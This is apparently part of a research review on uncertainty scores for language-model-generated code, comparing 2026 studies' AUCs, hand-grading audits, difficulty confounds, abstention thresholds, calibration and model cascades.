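### Checking a score without an oracle

A user without an oracle cannot calculate the AUC for their own problems, because that requires labels. The inequality from Valentin and colleagues gives a minimum error rate without labels, but that minimum is close to zero for the low-disagreement problems that a selective system would accept.

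Ravuri and Amarasinghe offer a different guarantee. They prove that a cluster whose true share of the model's programs is below the threshold becomes exponentially unlikely to reach it as the number of samples grows. The guarantee is about how often the model produces a behaviour, which can still be wrong. On problem F, every program makes the same mistake, so the cluster's share is 100%.

A language model can also supply the labels, either by writing tests or by judging the programs directly. Wei and colleagues consider model-written tests an unreliable oracle, especially for hard problems. A model that misreads a problem may write expected outputs that match its wrong programs. Problems it consistently gets wrong this way would then count as solved, which raises the AUC just as weak hidden tests do. When Rathnasuriya and Yang tested a language model as a direct judge, its AUCs for telling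 passing programs from failing ones were only 0.51 to 0.63.

That leaves grading some programs by hand. The precision of the resulting AUC depends mainly on how many failures the audit contains. For a true AUC of 0.80:

| Problems graded | Failures among them | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.06 | 0.68–0.92 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.56–1.00 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.74–0.86 |
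| 200 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.68–0.92 |

An audit of 50 problems can show that a score is better than guessing, but usually not which of two similar scores is better.

Hand grading is more useful for estimating how often the accepted programs are wrong. The user fixes a threshold, draws accepted programs at random and grades them. If 30 are all correct, the error rate among accepted programs is below about 10% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 programs, all correct, and below 1% takes about 300. Unlike a disagreement score, this audit can reveal errors that the sampled programs share, if the graders work from the problem statement. The graders should not see the uncertainty scores, since knowing that ten programs agree could make them less careful.

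Using the scores to choose which problems to grade can distort the AUC. Suppose the scores of the solved and unsolved problems follow two equally wide bell curves with an AUC of 0.80. Grading only the highest and lowest quarters of the scores would give an AUC of about 0.87, because it leaves out the middle, where the two groups overlap most. To avoid this, the user can draw problems at random, or grade more of the accepted programs and weight each problem in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

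## How well have the scores separated problems in practice?

Four studies from 2026 give the most direct evidence, with AUCs from about 0.5 to almost 0.9. All four label a problem by whether one particular program passes the tests. Their AUCs therefore measure how well a score predicts that program's success, which is easier to observe than whether the model could ever solve the problem.

### The four studies

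In May, He and colleagues tested SDE and DSDE on LiveCodeBench. They also reran three earlier scores: DiffTrust, semantic entropy with a language model judging which programs are equivalent, and HonestCoder, which compares programs by their text, embeddings and data flow.

| Model | Share solved | SDE | DSDE | DiffTrust | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
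| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.646 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.687 |

The first two rows are almost identical except for DiffTrust. The two models also have the same crash rate (21%), and the probe inputs cover the same share of lines in their programs (93.7%). Models that solve 31% and 49% of the problems should differ more than this, so the two rows may have been computed partly from the same programs. Treating the table as evidence about three models is safer.

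Bouchard and colleagues published their study in the same month, with five models, three languages and 1,711 problems. The label comes from the program that the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. These are the results for functional entropy, which is semantic entropy over clusters formed by a language model:

| Model | Python: solved | Python: AUC | Java: solved | Java: AUC | SQL: solved | SQL: AUC |
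|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.829 | 53% | 0.662 | 45% | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.857 | 51% | 0.628 | 45% | 0.674 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.857 | 48% | 0.701 | 24% | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.855 | 57% | 0.686 | 29% | 0.775 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 0.859 | 56% | 0.695 | 21% | 0.840 |

They computed two other scores from the same clusters: the number of clusters, and the share of samples equivalent to the returned program. One of the three scores had the highest AUC in 11 of the 15 settings, though some of the leads were tiny. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Java, the best of the three reached 0.665 and CodeBLEU reached 0.662, with a standard error of about 0.03. For GPT-4o on SQL, all three did worse than a much simpler score, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its program was correct. That score had an AUC of 0.818, compared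 with 0.778 for the best of the three.

*Code Is More Than Text*, from June, combines three signals. The first is the average entropy of the five most uncertain tokens in one program. The second is how much the wording differs among ten solution plans that the model writes in ordinary language. The third is the share of ten tests that the model's program fails, where the model also writes the tests and their expected outputs. Only the second signal measures disagreement between samples, and it compares plans rather than programs.

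Across five open models and four benchmarks, combining the three signals (tests, plans and token entropy) gave an average AUC of 0.776, only slightly above the 0.752 for the tests alone. The combination had the highest AUC in ten of the 20 model-benchmark pairs and tied for the highest in one. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, the three signals were only weakly correlated, at 0.10 to 0.18. Removing the tests lowered the combined AUC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing the plans lowered it only to 0.739 and removing the token entropy only to 0.746.

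The fourth study is much less encouraging. In October, Rathnasuriya and Yang reported that none of 17 scores exceeded 0.70 for any of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best score also varied by model and benchmark. On HumanEval+, it was perplexity (a measure of average token probability) for CodeLlama and a measure of text similarity between samples for DeepSeek-Coder. On MBPP+, a score based on how token probabilities vary across samples was best for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder.

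| Study | Signal | Program that sets the label | Models | Benchmark | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DSDE: outputs on probe inputs | First of ten samples | Four, up to Claude Opus 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 0.81–0.84 |
| He and colleagues | Semantic entropy: equivalence judged by a model | First of ten samples | Same four | LiveCodeBench | 0.61–0.69 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Functional entropy: equivalence judged by a model | Most likely token at each step | Five from Google and OpenAI | LiveCodeBench | 0.83–0.86 |
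| Bouchard and colleagues | Same | Same | Same five | MBPP problems in Java | 0.63–0.70 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Same | Same | Same five | LiveSQLBench | 0.67–0.84 |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Token entropy, plans and self-written tests | Most likely token at each step | Five open models, 14–32B | APPS (two levels), HumanEval, MBPP | 0.73–0.89 |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Best of 17: token probabilities, text similarity, model as judge | One generated program | Four open models, 7–8B | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | 0.60–0.70 |

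### Signal, model or benchmark?

How well a score separates problems probably depends on the type of signal it uses. Eight of the scores that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested use several samples, but they compare token probabilities or text, not how the programs behave. Comparing behaviour helped on LiveCodeBench, where Bouchard and colleagues found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for functional entropy, which compares behaviour, 0.74 to 0.81 for CodeBLEU and 0.58 to 0.76 for average token probability. They computed functional entropy without running any programs, so execution is not the only way to compare behaviour.

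But the signal can't be the whole explanation, because the text-based scores also did far better on LiveCodeBench than in the October study. The two studies share several kinds of score, which lets us compare them across benchmarks:

| Kind of score | Bouchard and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | Bouchard and colleagues, MBPP in Java | Rathnasuriya and Yang, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.52–0.62 |
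| Text similarity between samples | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Model judges whether the program is correct | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Clusters of equivalent programs | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | – |

On problems derived from MBPP, the optimistic study's results are close to the pessimistic study's, so most of the gap between the two seems to come from the difference in benchmarks. He and colleagues found the same drop for GPT-4o-mini, with DSDE falling from 0.844 on LiveCodeBench to 0.752 on MBPP.

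Java itself seems to make little difference, since DSDE did almost as well in Java as in Python on HumanEval-X, which has the same problems in each language. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate makes samples less varied, but their Python and Java problems come from different benchmarks.

A better explanation is that pass rates on the Java version of MBPP probably reflect something besides ability, such as vague descriptions or tests that reject reasonable solutions. Its tasks are meant for beginners, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53% of them and GPT-4o-mini solved 56%. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini was much stronger, solving 91% of the problems to GPT-4o-mini's 51%. Disagreement between samples can't flag failures caused by a vague description or a faulty test when all the samples agree.

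AUCs were still low on MBPP+, which has better tests and fewer problems than MBPP. Another likely cause is that its tasks vary less in difficulty than the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, where the wider range helps every score.

Model strength explains less of the difference in AUC than we might expect. Functional entropy had almost the same AUC on LiveCodeBench for models that solved 51% and 87% of the problems. But these comparisons don't include models as weak as those in the October study. *Code-MUE*, which runs the programs, unlike the October study, had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.77 for four models of about 7 billion parameters on HumanEval, under its any-of-100 label. Running the programs might therefore have improved the October results somewhat, but probably not to an AUC of 0.85.

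All four studies grade a single program, so the label explains little of the gap here. But it does limit how far the AUCs apply to a user who can draw 50 programs and check them all.

### The same score in different hands

A second disagreement is harder to explain. He et al. and Bouchard et al. both computed entropy over clusters judged by a language model, for GPT-4o-mini on the same 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. He et al. got an AUC of 0.607, while Bouchard et al. got 0.859. The gap is about 12 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

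The second group sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6 and may have used a better judge. But changing the judge moved their AUC by at most about 0.07, and DSDE gained only 0.009 when the temperature rose from 0.6 to 0.8. The rest of the difference probably comes from details such as how the prompt defines equivalence. Whatever the cause, the 0.607 is a poor guide to how well this type of score can perform, and DSDE's large lead disappears when we use the second group's figure instead.

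DiffTrust's result in the same comparison is also odd. For GPT-4o-mini, DiffTrust had an AUC of 0.534 and SDE had 0.826, although the two formulas are nearly equivalent except in how they treat crashes. The gap probably comes from that difference or from some other detail of the rerun by He and colleagues.

They attribute their scores' lead to measuring how far programs differ, but one of their tables casts doubt on this. For GPT-4o-mini, it lists an AUC of 0.826 for SDE and 0.824 for a score labelled only "SE". If SE is ordinary semantic entropy over the same execution clusters, which is the natural reading, weighting by distance added only 0.002. Most of the benefit would then come from having accurate clusters.

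Sharma and David's symbolic clustering method also did poorly in *Code Is More Than Text*, with an average AUC of about 0.60 over the 20 settings, even though it too compares what programs do. In each of the three studies that propose a score, the new score beats the older ones by a wide margin in at least some settings. These margins depend on how carefully the researchers implemented the competing methods. In one case, another group's result with nearly the same method was 0.25 higher.

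### Does the score say more than "this problem is hard"?

A score can reach a high AUC just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and a model solves 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. The score is higher for every hard problem than for any easy one, but random within each group. If we draw one solved and one unsolved problem at random, 81% of the time the solved one is easy and the unsolved one is hard, so the score ranks them correctly. In 1% of pairs the reverse is true and the score ranks them incorrectly. In the other 18%, both problems come from the same group and the score ranks them correctly half the time. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, although the AUC within each group is 0.50.

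*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measures this effect in real data, mostly from mathematics. For each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it predicted success from the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the answer itself. The AUC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 hard science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.917. Papers that predict correctness from a model's internal activity while it reasons report AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95, so much of their success may come from recognising difficult problems.

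A score that tracks difficulty is still useful here, because we want to know how hard a problem is for this model. The predictor above needed graded attempts to find that out. But if a difficulty label or a quick look at the prompt predicts failure equally well, there is no need to generate and compare ten programs.

LiveCodeBench labels each problem easy, medium or hard. He and colleagues report the AUC within each level:

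| Model and score | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DSDE | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.752 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.548 | 0.553 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DSDE | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.762 | 0.737 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.470 | 0.597 | 0.645 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, DSDE | 0.825 | 0.482 | 0.733 | 0.839 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, semantic entropy | 0.687 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.638 |

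For GPT-4o-mini, DSDE's AUC falls from 0.84 overall to an average of 0.79 within difficulty levels. It keeps about 85% of its advantage over guessing, so it clearly provides information beyond the difficulty label. Semantic entropy, in this implementation, has a much smaller advantage and keeps about 60% of it. DSDE's drop also accounts for about half of the AUC gap between LiveCodeBench and MBPP, which fits the idea that a wide range of difficulty raises the AUC.

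DSDE fails on the easy problems with Claude Opus 4.5, where its AUC is 0.48. He et al. attribute this to the small number of failures, since the model solved 95% of these problems. If a third of the benchmark is easy, there were about 16 failures, and the standard error is about 0.07. That is large but doesn't explain the result, because if the true AUC were 0.73, as on the medium problems, 0.48 would be more than three standard errors too low. All five scores in the study also had AUCs below 0.5 on the easy problems.

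These few failures are more likely to be of a different kind. A strong model may fail an easy problem because it misreads the problem the same way across samples or because the problem itself is faulty, and then its programs agree. If so, the scores will be worst at detecting the failures that users least expect.

An uncertainty score should separate problems better than their difficulty labels do. If the three difficulty levels are again assumed to be equal in size, calling every medium and hard problem "uncertain" would have an AUC of about 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas DiffTrust's was 0.606 in this study. Ranking hard problems as more uncertain than medium ones would presumably raise the labels' AUC further.

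Most real tasks come without a difficulty label, but every task has a prompt. Rathnasuriya and Yang computed six scores after the model had read the prompt and before it had written any code. For each model, this table compares the best of the six with the best of the 17 scores that use generated programs:

| Model | HumanEval+: prompt only | HumanEval+: with programs | MBPP+: prompt only | MBPP+: with programs |
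|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.590 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.590 | 0.632 | 0.600 | 0.696 |
| OpenCoder | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.560 | 0.681 | 0.620 | 0.629 |

Generating programs raised the average from 0.60 to 0.65, partly because the best score was then chosen from 17 instead of six. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the entropy of the first token, computed before the model wrote anything, separated problems better than any score computed from its programs.

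*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model will solve a problem. These simple classifiers read the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. Their AUCs were above 0.7 in most settings and above 0.8 in several, and they outperformed baselines that used the prompt's length or words. The tests were mostly on mathematics but included LiveCodeBench, where a problem counted as solved if one of five programs passed. The probes need graded examples for training and access to the model's internals, whereas a disagreement score needs neither. Even so, they make DSDE's 0.84 look less remarkable, because they can score a new problem without sampling any programs.

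### Program length

Answer length is another simple baseline, and Santilli and colleagues showed how it can distort an evaluation in question answering. An answer's probability shrinks as the answer gets longer, so longer answers look more uncertain. Some automatic graders also mark longer answers down for containing words that the reference answer lacks. When both happen, long answers get high uncertainty and a "wrong" label, which raises the AUC even if the uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness.

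A program's length doesn't affect how hidden tests grade it, so this distortion should not occur with code. Length can still legitimately help a score separate problems, because harder problems tend to need longer programs. Scores based on a program's few most uncertain tokens are especially likely to reflect length. For example, if each token independently had a 1% chance of being very uncertain, a 100-token program would contain at least one such token 63% of the time, and a 300-token program 95% of the time.

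Scores based on a program's most uncertain tokens did well in two of the studies. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the entropy at the single most uncertain token was usually the best score computed from one program, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 on LiveCodeBench. *Code Is More Than Text* reports an AUC of 0.81 for the five most uncertain tokens, for Qwen3-14B on the introductory APPS problems. Neither study reports results for program length as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the scores' performance is due to length.

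*Code-MUE* includes output length as a baseline. On CodeNet, a collection of contest programs, length did much worse than the paper's own disagreement score, with AUCs of 0.37 to 0.54 compared with 0.66 to 0.91. Length is still somewhat informative, since the AUC of 0.37 would become 0.63 if shorter outputs were treated as more uncertain.

### What instruction tuning changes

The scores could also improve or deteriorate as developers train models further. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on MBPP+, using average token confidence and average token entropy as scores:

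| Model and score | Base AUC | Tuned AUC | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, confidence | 0.439 | 0.565 | +0.126 | 0.045 to 0.209 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, entropy | 0.442 | 0.567 | +0.126 | 0.044 to 0.208 |
| OpenCoder, confidence | 0.523 | 0.509 | −0.014 | −0.091 to 0.065 |
| OpenCoder, entropy | 0.492 | 0.524 | +0.032 | −0.047 to 0.114 |

Before tuning, DeepSeek-Coder tended to be more confident in its failing programs than in its passing ones. Tuning reversed this, but the model's confidence still separated the two only slightly better than guessing.

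Tuning raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 and halved their average entropy. Its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the AUC hardly changed. If a user kept a confidence threshold chosen for the base model, far more of the tuned model's programs would exceed it, but the threshold would be no better at separating passing programs from failing ones.

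These results are about token confidence, and tuning could affect disagreement between samples differently. Tuning may also make a model's samples more alike, which would leave less disagreement to measure.

### Reasoning models, agents and larger tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, self-contained programs, and newer models have since replaced every model tested. DSDE's AUC was only 0.668 on BigCodeBench, where each task is to write a single function that calls software libraries, although He et al. describe this test as repository-scale.

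For models that reason before they answer, the most useful result is the 0.829 that Bouchard and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench. It rests on about 95 failures, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.88. Reasoning may weaken prompt-only signals more than scores computed from finished programs, which at least reflect the outcome of the reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the probes became steadily worse at predicting the success rate of GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, as its reasoning effort increased. This may be because longer reasoning lets the model solve problems that looked too hard at the start.

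Coding agents work on whole projects. They read files, run commands and submit a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each model five times per task. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, and 44% of its patches passed. All five of its patches failed on 19 tasks, which account for 68% of its failed runs.

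Mehta found that the five wrong patches for a task resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did. But patches for unrelated tasks edit different code, so they would differ in any case. To know whether disagreement could reveal these failures, we need to compare them with tasks that the model can solve. The averages allow a rough comparison, if they all use the same measure of textual similarity:

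| Model | Tasks where all five runs submitted and failed | Patch similarity on those tasks | Patch similarity on the other tasks (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 7 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Only Llama 4, the weakest of the four models, wrote clearly less similar patches for the tasks it never solved, which is the pattern that would make a disagreement score useful. GPT-5's patches were almost as similar on the tasks it never solved as on the others, and Claude's were more similar on the tasks it failed. Comparing text is a crude way to measure disagreement, as it is for short programs, and running the patched projects on the same inputs might separate the tasks better. This is much harder than calling a function, because a project may have no single input or output to compare.

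Shorter runs were more likely to come from tasks where every patch failed, though the correlation was weak (−0.26). The agent may have settled too early on a wrong explanation of the bug in these runs.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much higher figure for SWE-bench Verified, an AUC of 0.826 (95% interval 0.805 to 0.847). It scores each patch against a list of criteria and compares patches only within the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise the result. This is a good test of whether a score can select correct patches for a task, but it can't show whether the score identifies tasks the systems can't solve, because it has to leave out the 65 tasks that no system solved.

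## Is the separation good enough to act on?

An AUC of 0.84 doesn't determine how many wrong programs will get through. Suppose a model writes a correct program for 500 of 1,000 problems, and the user sets the threshold to accept 5% of the wrong programs, or 25. If the scores of right and wrong programs follow two equally wide bell curves, the same threshold accepts 41% of the right programs, or 203. About 11% of the accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 50% without the filter, but the user has also rejected 297 programs that would have worked.

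These 228 programs are worth accepting if the harm from one wrong program is less than the benefit from about eight correct ones.

The same calculation for other AUCs and other models:

| AUC | Right programs kept | Wrong among accepted, if the model solves 20% | If it solves 50% | If it solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 52% | 21% | 6% |
| 0.84 | 41% | 33% | 11% | 3% |
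| 0.95 | 75% | 21% | 6% | 2% |

The model's pass rate matters about as much as the uncertainty score. If a model solves 20% of problems, one in five accepted programs is wrong even when the score has an AUC of 0.95.

### One model against two

For each LiveCodeBench problem, Wei and colleagues returned one program from the largest cluster. They measured how many correct programs are accepted when the threshold also accepts 5% of the incorrect ones, and they compared one model's entropy with the pooled entropy of two models.

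They don't state how often an accepted program was wrong, but we can work it out from the accuracy they give for each accept-or-reject rule. (They label these accuracies as belonging to a 10% threshold, but they fit only the 5% one. For gpt-oss-20B, a rule that kept 81% of right programs and rejected 90% of wrong ones could not have an accuracy of 47%.)

| Model | Returned programs that pass | Right programs kept, one model | Wrong among accepted | Right programs kept, two models | Wrong among accepted |
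|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 40% | 9% | 72% | 5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 70% | 18% | 11% | 49% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 89% | 41% | 2% | 60% | 1% |

Pooling helps much more here than it did for the correlations, because one model's confident mistakes matter most at a strict threshold, and the second model often reveals them. The numbers for gpt-oss-20B are imprecise, though, because it failed only about 58 problems, so 5% of its wrong programs is three programs.

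For Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B alone, the share of right programs kept almost exactly doubles when the limit on wrong programs goes from 5% to 10%, as we would expect if the problems with zero disagreement already contain about 10% of the wrong programs or more. In that case, no threshold accepts only 5% of the wrong programs, and the published figure amounts to accepting some of the tied problems at random. Zero is the lowest possible score, so users can't set a stricter threshold. Even at the strictest one, about one in ten accepted programs is wrong with Qwen3-Coder-30B alone.

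The paper's main reported gain of 53% is a relative improvement in the accuracy of the accept-or-reject decision. Accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness here because it gives equal weight to rejecting a correct program and accepting a buggy one. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the pooled rule is 63% accurate, but accepting every program would be 70% accurate.

### Two abstention rules

Sharma and David tested abstention with five programs per problem from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, clustered by symbolic execution. They counted the top-ranked program as right if it passed more than 90% of the tests. Wrong programs far outnumbered right ones, so they removed some wrong ones at random. They chose the threshold that classified the most programs correctly on one half of the data, tested it on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. Using the better of their two scores, they classified 81.2%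 of programs correctly, compared with 36.5% using the model's log-probabilities.

They report a false positive rate of 0.02% in the introduction and 0.01% in the results, where a false positive is a wrong program that the rule accepts. Neither figure looks right, because LiveCodeBench had 831 problems at the time and a single false positive would be 0.12%. For the baseline, correct decisions, false positives and false negatives add up to about 100% of programs, but for the two entropy scores they add up to only 98.7% and 98.1%. The missing 1% to 2% is probably the false positives, whose rate was written as a fraction (0.01 or 0.02) and printed with a percent sign.

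The paper doesn't report how many programs the rule rejected in total. The correct programs it rejected made up 17.5% of the test set with the better score and 20.3% with the other score. If half of the programs in the test set were correct, the rule with the better score rejected about two thirds of all programs, including 35% of the correct ones, and about 4% of the programs it accepted were wrong. On a set where only a fifth of the programs are correct, which is closer to this model's ability, about 14% of the programs the same rule accepted would be wrong.

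Even so, this result is surprisingly good. The bell-curve calculation would require an AUC of about 0.95 to produce it, whereas *Code Is More Than Text* found about 0.60 for the same kind of clustering. The method also treats two programs as equivalent if it finds no difference within ten seconds, which should make the model look certain about some complicated wrong programs. The paper reporting this result calls the correlation between uncertainty and correctness strong in the abstract and weak in the introduction. On easy problems, the two entropy scores correlate moderately with correctness for GPT-3.5 (−0.56 and −0.51) and weakly for CodeGen-6B-mono (−0.24 and −0.31).

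Ravuri and Amarasinghe got useful results with 100 sampled programs per problem. Their system abstains if the largest cluster of programs is too small. The largest cluster was correct on 108 of 212 LiveCodeBench problems, and under their 2% error limit the system still answered 78 of those 108, or 72%.

The 2% limit seems to be a share of all 212 problems rather than of the answers returned. The 1% limit allows 54 correct answers, more than the 33 under the zero-error limit, so it must let through at least one error. But one error in 55 answers is 1.8%, which would already exceed a 1% limit on the answers returned. If so, the 2% limit allows three or four wrong answers, or 4% to 5% of the answers the user receives. That is close to the result from Wei and colleagues for Qwen3-8B with a second model.

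They also tested single models. For each, they set the threshold so that the system solved as many problems as one random program would.

| Model | Problems answered correctly | Problems answered wrongly | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.8% | 11.9% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.5% | 9.5% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0% | 9.5% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 4.1% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.7% | 12.3% | 36% |

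I think this is the best case for abstention, because the user loses nothing compared with taking a single program. A random program from GPT-4o would be wrong on 63% of the problems, while the filtered system is wrong on 4% and answers the rest correctly or not at all. The system needs many samples per problem, and the researchers needed the grades to set each threshold.

A few consistent errors determine how cautious such a system has to be. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe excluded 14 problems where the models had overlooked a constraint and 17 where the models had chosen the wrong algorithm, the number of problems the system could answer without error rose from 33 to 78.

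Asking the model to abstain takes less compute than sampling programs, but it doesn't seem to work, at least for small models. Rathnasuriya and Yang told four open models to write code only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know". The models tended to write code anyway. For example, when asked for a program that checks whether a number is a difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares.

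### Does a threshold transfer?

A user without graded problems has to take a threshold from elsewhere. Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked programs by average token confidence and kept only the most confident ones, and their results show that a borrowed threshold can work badly.

On MBPP+, keeping the top 10% raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% to 66%, and keeping the top 25% raised Qwen2.5-Coder's from 66% to 80%. OpenCoder's accuracy did not improve. It was 71% overall, 71% in the top 10% and 67% in the top 25%. The top 10% is only 38 programs, so even CodeLlama's gain has a wide margin of error.

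On BigCodeBench, the top 10% contained no passing programs for CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder. These models pass 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks, so a random sample of the same size, 114 programs, would include about seven and nine passing ones, respectively. The chance of drawing none is below one in 2,000 for either. For CodeLlama, even the top 25% contained none. In some failing programs, even the least certain tokens had high confidence, which might reflect repetitive or boilerplate code, though the paper doesn't test this.

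They advise against reusing thresholds across models or workloads. Their results are for token confidence, and scores based on running the programs may do better because fluent boilerplate would be less likely to distort them. But a fixed threshold on an execution-based score can also correspond to different levels of error on different benchmarks. Where DiffTrust found no disagreement, for example, the mean error was almost four times as high on MBPP as on HumanEval.

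A more careful approach is to set the threshold on a graded sample of the user's own problems. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) proposes an algorithm for this. It looks for the lowest confidence threshold that keeps the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones below a chosen limit. If no threshold does, it returns the threshold with the lowest error rate it can guarantee, along with that rate. The algorithm grades programs with generated unit tests, so its guarantee depends on the quality of those tests. The guarantee also requires new problems to resemble the graded ones.

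### Turning the score into a probability

Calibration might solve the threshold problem by converting scores into probabilities, so that a user could ask for programs with at least a 95% chance of passing. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried two standard methods: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never reverses direction. They fitted each on 80% of the programs and tested it on the other 20%, rotating which programs were held out.

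They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better. Someone who quotes the overall pass rate p for every program gets a Brier score of p(1 − p), so they also report

Skill = 1 − Brier score / [p(1 − p)]

For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Platt scaling improved the Brier score of average token confidence from 0.459 to 0.248. Always predicting the 46% pass rate also gives 0.248, and the skill, which measures improvement over that baseline, was 0.001. On BigCodeBench, the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, again with a skill of 0.001. The highest skill for any model and score on MBPP+ was 0.041.

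Calibration rescales a score but can't add information to it, and these token scores contain little. In the bell-curve model with half of the problems solved, a perfectly calibrated score has a skill of only about 0.03 if its AUC is 0.60, and about 0.35 if its AUC is 0.84. So I expect calibration to be much more useful for a good execution-based score, although this study doesn't test one.

### Passing hard problems to a larger model

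A false alarm is less costly if the system responds by trying harder instead of giving up. Wei and colleagues built a cascade on this principle. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B each write five programs and may repair them using the public examples. The system discards programs that still fail those examples and scores the rest:

Score = 0.5 × share of programs that pass the public examples − 0.5 × normalised entropy

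Normalised entropy is the pooled entropy divided by its maximum for that number of clusters. If the score is at least 0.3, the system returns a program from the largest cluster. Otherwise it passes the problem to a stronger model, which writes 15 programs.

With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the stronger model, the cascade solved 86.1% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for an earlier method that draws and repairs 20 programs from the stronger model for every problem. The cascade used 64.9% less computation but failed on about eight more of the 511 problems. With gpt-oss-20B as the stronger model, it used 63.1% less computation and solved 88.7%, compared with 90.6% for the earlier method.

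The saving depends on a well-placed threshold:

| Threshold | Problems kept by the small models | Correct among them | Correct among those added by this step | Solved overall | Computation (large model alone: 7.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 94.7% | – | 86.7% | 3.25 |
| 0.4 | 61.6% | 93.3% | 81% | 86.5% | 2.92 |
| 0.3 | 69.8% | 92.1% | 83% | 86.1% | 2.47 |
| 0.2 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 18% | 79.2% | 1.90 |

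Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 adds problems that the small models mostly solved, but lowering it further to 0.2 adds problems that they mostly failed. If the samples count equally, this is because the system at 0.3 keeps a problem only if at least six of ten programs pass the public examples and all of those agree. At 0.2, it also keeps problems where only four or five programs pass, and some where a passing program disagrees with the others. The amount of entropy hardly matters at 0.3, the chosen threshold, because any disagreement is enough to send the problem on. Wei and colleagues seem to have picked 0.3 from results on the same benchmark, and on a new set of problems the small models might start failing most of the added problems at a different threshold.

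A threshold of 0.5 requires all ten programs to pass the public examples and agree with one another. Even then, 5% of the returned programs (about 15 problems) were wrong. On these problems, programs from two models consistently made the same error, and the public examples did not expose it.

Neither half of the score works well alone. With both halves, 92% of the programs returned by the first stage were correct, compared with 74% using only the entropy and 68% using only the public examples. Entropy alone fails because a single surviving program has no others to be compared with, so it gets an uncertainty of zero even if it is wrong. Replacing the two small models with Qwen3-Coder-30B alone lowered the share of correct programs from 92% to 87%.

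### Where to spend more samples

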